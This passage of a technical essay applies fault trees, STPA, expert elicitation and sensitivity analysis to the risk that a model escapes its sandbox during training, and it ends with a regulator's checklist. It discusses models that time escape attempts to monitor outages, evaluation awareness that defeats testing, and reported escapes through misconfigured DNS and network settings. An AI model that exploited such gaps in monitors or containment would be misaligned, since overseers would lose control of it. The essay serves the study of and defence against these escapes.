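or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Adding a fourth identical component would hardly help, because the second term would stay the same.

AI developers face this problem when they use copies of one model as monitors. If each monitor misses 5% of escape attempts, three independent monitors would all miss about one attempt in 8,000. If the monitors are copies, and a tenth of their misses come from a shared blind spot, all three would miss about one attempt in 200. Copies are cheap to run, but a different kind of monitor, such as a simple program that counts outgoing bytes, may add more protection.

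If the analyst can name the common cause, it should appear in the tree as an event of its own. Let E be the theft of an administrator's password that lets the model both change the network rules and silence the monitor. E now belongs in both brackets:

A AND (B1 OR B2 OR E) AND (C OR D OR E).

Because E satisfies both brackets, A and E form a new minimal cut set with only two events. If E has a probability of 0.001, the total risk rises to about 16.5 in 100,000, or 2.5 times the original figure. A broken signature scheme could have the same effect if the developer used it both to control network access and to authenticate halt orders.

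Even a small tree has many possible links of this kind, since five events form ten pairs and ten events form 45. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that most current models of AI risk assume independence, though the assumption is rarely justified. It also warns that modelling every link can add so many uncertain numbers that the result gets worse. A sensible compromise is to examine the pairs that share a minimal cut set, because links matter most there.

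### Why a capable model is not a random component

Unlike a worn pump, a capable model might wait until the monitor is down or look for a hole in the containment before it attempts anything. If the model acts whenever a hole exists, A is certain once containment has failed, and the original risk rises tenfold, to 6.5 in 10,000. If the monitor is also less able to detect attempts in those cases, the risk reaches about 5.5 in 1,000, which is 85 times the first estimate. Someone who checked the table's five entries one at a time could still find them all reasonable.

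Adaptation causes a similar problem. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose first 100 phishing attempts fail. The attacker learns from the failures, so the 101st attempt is more dangerous than the record suggests. Similarly, if ordinary programs trigger a software flaw only once in a million operations, that rarity may offer little protection against a model searching for the flaw. For B1, the developer needs the probability that the sandbox contains a flaw the model can find, which may be much higher than the rate at which the sandbox fails in normal use.

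Training can also change the numbers during the run. If attempts that the monitor catches earn a lower reward, reinforcement learning may favour attempts that the monitor misses, which would raise C. Fault trees handle such feedback poorly. NASA's handbook tells analysts to cut loops out of the tree, because otherwise a system would appear as a cause of its own failure. A developer could re-estimate C at each checkpoint, but C could change again before the next one.

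Safety engineers have faced a milder version of this problem with human operators. Their trees often include steps an operator might forget, but Stamatelatos and colleagues say the trees generally leave out wrong actions an operator might take, because the possibilities are hard to limit and their probabilities hard to assess. A model that can write and run its own code has even more possible wrong actions.

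*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. It argues that standard fault trees can be insufficient because an AI system can create failure paths that no diagram contains. The argument is strongest for the model itself. Most of the events in the example concern software, settings and staff, which engineers can study in the usual way, but the model may be able to influence all of them.

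One cautious response is to set A to 1 and assume that the model will try to escape. The submission then doesn't depend on a guess about the model's intentions, and the tree rests on the same assumption as a containment proof that allows for any action. This makes the estimate ten times higher in the example, but it still doesn't show how good the model will be at getting past the safeguards.

### Fault trees and risk assessments for AI

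*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that hazard analysis has a well-established literature but has been used comparatively little for frontier AI systems.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a much larger accident than an escape from a sandbox. In their top event, an AI system improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than people, gains a decisive advantage over them and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

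- Self-improvement of this kind can produce a superintelligence.
- People build an AI system that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The six conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a system able to defeat its containment would probably also be hard to deter. The chance that all six hold therefore probably can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities, which would give one in 64 if each condition had an even chance. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter a system with such an advantage, in which case the last condition would offer no protection.

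Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use for some parts of the tree. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before self-improvement starts, including safe goals, goals that stay the same, and openness to later correction. If any one of these is enough, the safeguards fail only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?" and leave it open. If each measure had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability that the safeguards fail would be 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. A developer could also leave such a gate open and report both results, which is more honest than choosing one.

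They also include a branch for mathematical proofs that the system's goals will be safe. This safeguard can fail if nobody attempts a proof, the theory is mistaken, the software does not match the theory, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. The same approach would suit a training run. After proving the sandbox correct, the developer would replace B1 with events such as "the theorem leaves out a route to the network" and "the cluster is running a different version of the software". The probabilities of these events may be small, but they are not zero, so the proof could achieve at most the 9% improvement in the example.

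Barrett and Baum's tree is too coarse for a submission about one run, since the whole run fits inside the second of their six conditions. Touzet and colleagues offer a smaller example, whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". The causes include convincing fake media, human oversight that fails to detect them, precise targeting of voters and amplification by recommendation algorithms. The example is only an illustration, but it contains two mistakes to avoid. It joins the causes with ANDs and ORs but no brackets, so it is unclear whether amplification alone would be enough to cause the top event. It also doesn't define "destabilizes", so two analysts could disagree about whether the top event had happened.

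Touzet and colleagues' advice on combining methods is more useful. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and branches according to whether each safeguard succeeds. For the training run, it would start with the model's attempt, then branch on whether containment holds, whether monitoring detects the attempt and whether the halt order works. A separate fault tree would explain how each safeguard could fail. Because the analyst considers each safeguard in the case where the earlier ones have already failed, they are less likely to use the monitor's ordinary miss rate by mistake.

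For more complicated links they recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a table giving its probability for each combination of its causes. The networks can represent common causes directly, but the tables grow quickly. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and a developer is unlikely to have good data for most of them.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the whole of probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers built around fault trees and event trees. An assessor starts from a list of the system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor looks for hazards and traces the steps between the system and the harm in both directions. The list is meant to keep assessors from considering only the dangers people already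 discuss. Jackson and colleagues add that the method covers harm from incompetence as well as competence. In a training run, for example, a model might damage an outside server by mistake while trying to install a package.

The assessor places each risk in a broad band, such as a factor of ten, instead of giving an exact probability. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, the scheme has six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, and suggests this formula:

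P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse).

Each term is conditional on the previous one, so the formula doesn't assume independence. It suits misuse by people better than an escape during training, though a developer could write a similar chain for an escape. The bands also avoid false precision. In the worked example, "between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000" would be easier to defend than 6.54 in 100,000, but even this band would be wrong if containment failures stopped the monitor from detecting problems.

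Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee complete safety. Jackson and colleagues note that risk models cover only a selection of scenarios, so many of these models may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. This is a serious problem for a safety submission, which has to show that the risk is below a limit. Jackson and colleagues also found no agreement on whether fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks are best for AI, and they suggest building several models and comparing them. If the network rules are the weakest point in every model, the developer can reasonably fix them first, even if the models give different totals for the risk.

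### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from a different idea of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed it, argues that safety belongs to a whole system and that analysts cannot establish it by examining the parts separately. Instead of looking for broken components, they look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. The method has four stages:

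1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, including people, teams and programs, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller did not give it, gave it in the wrong circumstances, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for too long or too short a time.
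4. Work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published safety-case sketch for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works with confidential code, and the hazard is that it might send the code to outsiders. One of the commands is to shut the agent down. The stage-three questions show that staff could fail to give this command during a leak, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent off longer than necessary.

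The late order is the most instructive. In the scenario Mylius describes, the security team notices the attempt but lets the agent carry on, because the research is valuable and competitors are close behind. The team believes extra monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The monitor, the alert and the off switch all work. A fault tree could include this sequence, but an analyst who went through the components asking how each might break would probably miss it. In other scenarios in the study, an ordinary software bug goes unnoticed because nobody checks whether a safeguard worked, or the agent persuades a human reviewer to trust it.

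The study shows that STPA can produce useful questions about frontier AI, but it is weak evidence that the method works better than others. Mylius analysed a scenario on paper, without access to a company's real system, and explored only a few of the unsafe commands in detail. The original sketch was never meant to be complete, so it is not surprising that the analysis found gaps. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them, and recommends that companies try the method on a real system. He cites an encouraging trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing services. According to Google, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

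STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show on its own that a developer has met a numerical limit. But an analyst can use it before drawing a fault tree, then include what it reveals in the tree. In the worked example, D covers only a halt order that fails. If the analyst adds the event "staff postpone the halt order" to the bracket with C and D, with an invented probability of 0.05, the risk rises from about 6.5 to 11.7 in 100,000, although every component is as reliable as before.

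## Putting probabilities on the fault tree

The worked example used invented probabilities. A developer preparing a real submission can draw on records of past failures, tests and expert judgement. Nuclear engineers have relied on all three since the 1970s, and reactors have now run long enough for an early prediction to be checked against what happened.

### What reactors have shown

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, examined two American plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Until then, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor had no method for quantifying the safety of ordinary power reactors, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). They instead made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents.

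In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. The group urged wider use of fault trees, but it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

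One accident does not refute the estimate. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 22%.

The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure predicts about one melted core. There have been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the figure were right and reactors failed independently, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The study also never examined Chernobyl's reactor design. It took decades of operation to learn that the estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three to five. That is still a respectable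 result for a first attempt.

AI developers have far fewer training runs to count, and they change their methods between runs. But they have records for some of the basic events, such as how often engineers misconfigure a network rule or how long staff take to answer an alert at night.

### The limit US regulators use

The Future of Life Institute cites nuclear power as a precedent for the quantified limits it wants on AI risk. It says the US allows a nuclear plant only if government-appointed experts approve a company's study putting the annual meltdown risk at "less than one in a million". Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents contradict both that number and the legal role the institute gives it.

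The usual benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 100 times looser than one in a million. The NRC adopted that benchmark for a trial period in 1983 and left it out of its final policy in 1986. But in 1990 the commissioners called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", and the staff kept using it. At a rate of one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of even one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years would have been one in 200.

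The one-in-a-million figure is for a different event, a large release of radioactive material into the environment. A core can melt without causing a large release if the containment building holds. In the 1986 policy, the figure was only a guideline "proposed (for further study)" (NRC 1998). The NRC staff then tried to define a large release and found that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the agency's health objectives. In June 1993, the commissioners let the staff stop working on the definition.

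The NRC uses its quantitative objectives mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. A plant has to comply with the regulations, but meeting the objectives is not a condition for a licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that risk calculations were still too uncertain for the objectives to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". The 1986 policy adopted two objectives, both concerning people who live near a plant. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of fatal cancer. According to NRC (1997), the staff have applied such goals without saying how confident they are that a plant meets them.

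In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety explained that it did not rely on a much lower limit for core melts because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make such a limit hard to demonstrate with high confidence. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melted core leads to a large release. In the NRC's later version, containment should fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. Together with the first benchmark, this allows one such failure per 100,000 reactor-years. A regulator could similarly set one limit on how often a model gets out of its containment and another on how often staff then fail to stop it, because each is easier to check than a single very low limit.

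### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If a self-driving car has covered a million miles without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at the same confidence level is about three per million miles.

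Testing the top event of the worked example directly is out of the question. To support its figure of 6.5 in 100,000 per run, a developer would need about 46,000 runs in which nothing went wrong. Testing the basic events separately takes much less effort:

| Event | Probability in the example | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox flaw (B1) | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Wrong network rule (B2) | 0.01 | 300 |
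| Monitor misses an attempt (C) | 0.05 | 60 |
| Halt order fails (D) | 0.01 | 300 |

A developer could run 300 halt drills in a few weeks. But it can multiply the resulting bounds only if the events are independent. Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all four bounds hold may be as low as 80%.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flight (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing software to that standard would take infeasibly long. Running several separately written programs side by side does not solve this, because multiplying their failure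 rates requires evidence that they fail independently, and gathering that evidence would take about as much testing as the whole system would. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what someone should believe after a long run without failures. If that person began with no firm view of the failure rate, and the system has worked for a time t, the chance that it will work for a further time s is about

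t/(t + s).

After a year without failure, the odds of another such year are only about even. Being 99% confident about the coming year would require 99 years without failure. Someone who starts with strong grounds for confidence needs less testing, but the argument then rests mostly on those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini considered good engineering practice, experience with similar products and formal proofs, and did not think any of these could justify claims as strong as those made in aviation.

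This arithmetic assumes that the system behaves the same in tests as in use. A worn valve does behave the same in both, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 30,000 of three million trials then provide evidence about its behaviour when it believes the situation is real, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies. Experts at the 2026 workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues listed such "evaluation awareness" among their worries about using test results in risk models.

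The problem affects some parts of the tree more than others. A halt drill tests software and staff, so what the model believes hardly matters. Engineers can test the monitor with escape attempts they write themselves, although a capable model might think of better ones. Tests meant to show that the model would never try to escape lose most of their value.

### Asking experts

When records and tests can't supply a probability, an analyst has to ask experts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats this as normal and argues that rough expert probabilities are all that is available when a choice cannot be avoided. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting about risk tiers for AI, recommends numbers where possible and systematic qualitative modelling otherwise.

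SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has developed one of the most detailed methods. The method is meant to cover both loss of control over AI systems and misuse by people, but SaferAI has tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into steps and estimate the risk without AI. Then they pick a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and ask experts questions such as "If this is the hardest task a model can solve, how likely is a criminal group using it to succeed at this step?"

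For each step, every expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each step from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total risk. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

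To test whether reviewers would notice bad inputs, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and the figures were for attacks without AI, the kind people know most about.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability.

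The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the capability of the imagined model. Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

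The team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound because the method multiplies the factors together. If ten factors are each 25% too high, the total is about nine times too high. The humans' and the model's estimates of the total increase in risk due to AI could differ by more than a factor of ten. When the totals were simulated from the human estimates alone, a few very large values pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

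A further result shows how an estimate can go wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake. In two of the nine scenarios that the simulated experts assessed, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Part of the reason was that they thought AI tools might get in an attacker's way. They had also given narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. The method calculates an average from the lowest value a, the best guess m and the highest value b:

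average = (a + 4m + b)/6.

With a = 4, m = 10 and b = 196, the average is 40. If an expert lowers b to 16 but keeps the same best guess, m, the average falls to 10, and a reviewer who looked only at best guesses would not see the change.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that others can see where they disagree.

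Experts estimating the risks of a training run would probably do worse, because models escaping from sandboxes don't have the long history that ransomware has. Jackson and colleagues found that few people understand both AI and the relevant field. Simulated experts are cheaper, but their estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and this circularity gets worse as models improve. Past incidents are hard to use as a check because the records often don't show what AI contributed. Predictions about catastrophes can't be compared with outcomes because there are none yet, and waiting for some would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

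One partial substitute is sensitivity analysis, which means changing each number to see how much the total changes. In the worked example, the total is about ten times as sensitive to the probability of a wrong network rule as to that of a sandbox flaw, so the developer should spend the experts' limited time on the network rule.

### Failures nobody has listed

All these methods assign probabilities only to events that someone has thought of. The NRC's advisory committee named "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" as a limitation of reactor studies in 1987. Analysts usually address this by adding a "leak" term, an event that stands for any unlisted cause, and joining it to the known causes with an OR gate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the term's importance but set it to zero for simplicity. Zero is the least cautious value for a safety submission because it assumes that the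 list of causes is complete.

For routine faults, a developer can estimate the leak from its own records. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events so far. Suppose the developer has recorded 40 containment faults, and six of them had causes that occurred only once. About 15% of future faults should then have new causes. If the tree lists only the known causes, the true probability of a hole in the containment is about 18% higher than the tree's figure, and so is the risk of the top event. This correction is modest because it assumes that future faults will resemble past ones. A more capable model could break that assumption by finding kinds of fault that no earlier model could exploit.

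*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses failures with no record. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on history see only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that the process be repeated regularly.

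American insurers already do half of this for terrorism, because a government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a specific attack. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, at a stated time and with a stated wind. That detail lets an insurer look up which of the affected buildings and workers it covers. A scenario for a training run could be equally specific about which service the model uses to escape, who is on call and which log records the first sign of the escape. Writing out each step can also expose a weak scenario, because one that needs six unlikely steps is less frightening when they are all listed.

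Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that this approach gives better estimates than history alone, and that the two teams should stay independent. They do not expect it to remove all the uncertainty. Every new scenario adds to the estimated risk, so a company that has to stay below a limit benefits if its team thinks of fewer scenarios. That is a good reason to have outsiders write at least some of them.

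### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A missing pathway is one way for a risk estimate to be wrong. The analyst may also have used the wrong gate or made a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

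P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Flaws are common enough to take seriously. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of four to eight megatons. They had ignored a reaction involving one form of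 lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One analysis put the risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it reported. The collider's safety case had relied on this analysis for five years of operation when two researchers noticed a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower.

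Some experts give probabilities far below two in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. As the paper argues, the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

The same formula applies to the training run. The tree gave a risk of 6.5 in 100,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it omits a main pathway, and that the risk of the accident is 1% in that case. Then

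P(X) = 0.000065 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00056,

or about 5.6 in 10,000. This is more than eight times the tree's own figure, and 89% of it comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong. The perfect proof of the sandbox, which lowered the original estimate by 9%, now lowers the total by only 1%.

Both new inputs are guesses, and the total depends heavily on them. The following table gives the risk per 100,000 runs:

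| Chance that the tree is flawed | Risk 0.1% if flawed | Risk 1% if flawed | Risk 10% if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 16 | 106 |
| 5% | 11 | 56 | 506 |
| 20% | 25 | 205 | 2,005 |

Leaving out the second term amounts to setting it to zero, which is itself a guess, and the least plausible one. This answers the objection that including the term replaces a careful calculation with two invented numbers. An error could mean that the real risk is lower than the estimate, but not as easily as it could mean that the risk is higher, because an estimate already close to zero has little room below it and a great deal above.

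Ord and colleagues also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating the chance that a risk analysis is flawed by considering separately whether its theory is adequate, whether the model built on that theory is adequate and whether the calculations are correct. In a fault tree, the theory includes the assumption that an AI system's behaviour can be treated as an event with a fixed probability, and the model is the set of events and gates. If a reviewer gives the theory a 1% chance of being inadequate, the model a 3% chance and the arithmetic a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are sound is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95%. The reviewer can reduce the chance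 of an arithmetic error in an afternoon by repeating the calculation, but reducing the chance of a flaw in the theory or the model takes much more work.

A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose another team uses a different method and also arrives at 6.5 in 100,000, with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the two teams' errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and the total falls from 56 to about 9 in 100,000. Physicists used a series of arguments like this to defend the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued first that any black holes it made would evaporate. If black holes were stable instead, cosmic rays should have made them too, without doing harm. The collider's black holes could then be dangerous only if black holes could quickly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they cannot. If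 that argument also failed, stable and neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. Two fault trees that the same company builds from the same list of hazards would give much less protection, because the same pathway could be missing from both.

### What survives a wrong total

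Engineers who defend these calculations usually value them more for comparing designs than for the final number. NRC staff who reviewed the safety goals in 1985 found risk studies very valuable for setting priorities. The advisory committee agreed, but wanted regulators to use the results alongside traditional safety reviews.

The worked example shows why comparisons between cut sets are more reliable than absolute probabilities. If the estimated probability that the model attempts to escape is wrong by a factor of 100, the probability of every cut set is wrong by the same factor, and their ranking stays the same. Wrong network rules remain a bigger problem than sandbox flaws unless the developer has underestimated the flaws by more than a factor of ten relative to the rules. An error of that size is possible, since a capable model may find flaws that ordinary programs rarely trigger, but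 the reviewer now knows that this error would change the decision and can check for it.

An unlisted pathway also matters less if it is the same in both designs. Eliminating mistakes in the network rules lowers the tree's estimate from 6.5 to 0.6 in 100,000. With the allowance for a flawed tree, the total falls from 56 to 51 in 100,000. The allowance hardly changes the absolute size of the improvement, which is still worth making. But a company that advertised a 91% reduction in risk would be misleading people, because the total falls by about 10%.

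Jackson and colleagues note that rough or incomplete estimates can be enough for setting priorities, but enforcing a limit may require conservative upper bounds. A developer can therefore use a tree with doubtful numbers to decide what to fix first, but may be unable to show that the run meets a limit of one in 100,000.

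## How a regulator could judge a submission

A regulator who receives proofs, forecasts and a fault tree in one file has to decide whether together they justify starting the run. Suppose a company wants to give an existing model a large reinforcement learning run, and makes five claims:

- **Sandbox.** No program in the sandbox can send data to a computer outside the cluster. The company supplies a machine-checked proof.
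- **Privacy.** The training is differentially private, with ε = 1, for every customer record in the data.
- **Forecast.** The finished model will solve fewer than 40% of the tasks on a test of cyberattack skills.
- **Fault tree.** The probability that the model acts on outside systems and staff don't stop it in time is 6.5 in 100,000.
- **Control.** The model "will remain controllable".

The reviewer can ask five questions about this file, in this order:

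1. Is the theorem about the system that will run?
2. Which assumptions carry it, and who tested them?
3. Which harms does no claim cover?
4. Who checked the tree independently?
5. What change or checkpoint reopens the approval?

### Matching the proof to the cluster

Rerunning the proof checker is easy. The reviewer then has to compare the software and settings named in the theorem with those on the cluster, checking the settings as carefully as the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet.

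In OpenAI's September escape, the model exploited misconfigured DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A network filter can block every direct connection while a DNS server still exchanges messages with the outside, so the sandbox proof has to cover that server too.

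The privacy guarantee can fail the same test. The proof may assume that the program picks each batch of examples at random, but many training programs shuffle the data and go through it in order, which can reveal more about each record. A reviewer can read the code to see which method the program uses. The forecast and the control claim don't rest on a theorem, so this test doesn't apply to them.

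### Testing the assumptions

The reviewer should ask who tested each assumption, when, and with what result. For the sandbox proof, this includes the assumptions about the hardware and about any cryptography that protects a route out of the sandbox.

The fault-tree figure depends on how well the monitor works after containment has failed. OpenAI ran a relevant test by replaying records of July's Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI already knew about that escape when it improved the system, and the next escape may look different.

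The tree also makes assumptions about what happens after a good alert. Business Today reports that in September the monitor flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run still went on for hours, even though a developer who had tested only the alert would have recorded a success.

To judge the forecast, the reviewer should ask for every forecast the company made before earlier runs, including the inaccurate ones. The control claim states no assumptions, so the reviewer can't test it as written. *Affirmative safety*, the 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, suggests an experiment that would provide some evidence. Someone prepares a set of models, perhaps 100, that all behave the same way in tests. An unknown number of them will disregard instructions when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. The developer has to identify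 those models by examining the internal workings of the whole set. If the developer's tools miss some of them, finding no problem in the real model is only weak evidence that it has none.

### Missing harms and independent checks

A regulator can find gaps with a simple table that has harms as rows and the submission's claims as columns. Wasil and colleagues offer eight categories of harm to start from, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, concentration of power and widespread loss of control. The invented file doesn't address biological weapons. The sandbox proof doesn't cover an employee who carries the weights out on a drive, and no claim covers a model that plants faults in code the company will use later.

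The same paper gives one in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for loss of control. The file's figure of 6.5 in 100,000 is for an escape, which need not end in catastrophe. If the limit applied to each run, the developer would still have to show that no more than about 15% of such escapes lead to lasting loss of control, and the file contains no argument for that.

One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient". A regulator could require every developer to make this claim, so that someone has to defend the view that its list of threats is complete.

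A second team should check the fault tree by building its own before seeing the developer's, then comparing the two trees' minimal cut sets. In the invented file, only the company's safety staff have checked the tree, so the reviewer should treat its structure as untested. For any outside check, the reviewer should ask who chose and paid the checkers and who could stop them from publishing.

### When the approval lapses, and a verdict on each claim

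The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an expiry rule. The developer allows for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and for extra training of up to 10% of the computation used in pretraining. It must prepare a new safety case if the model exceeds either margin. For a model pretrained with 10²⁶ operations, the training margin is 10²⁵ operations, which a large reinforcement learning run could exceed.

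One expiry date for the whole file would be too crude, because different events undermine different claims:

| Claim | Verdict | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Established under assumptions about settings, hardware and other routes out | Any change to the network or software; a newly discovered flaw |
| Privacy | Established, once the reviewer has matched the code to the proof | More updates, less noise or new data |
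| Forecast | A judgement, supported by data from earlier models | A checkpoint that scores above the expected range |
| Fault tree | The arithmetic is established; the gates and probabilities are judgements | An incident, a new tool or a change in staffing |
| Control | A judgement, and too vague to test | The company should rewrite it before anyone reviews it |

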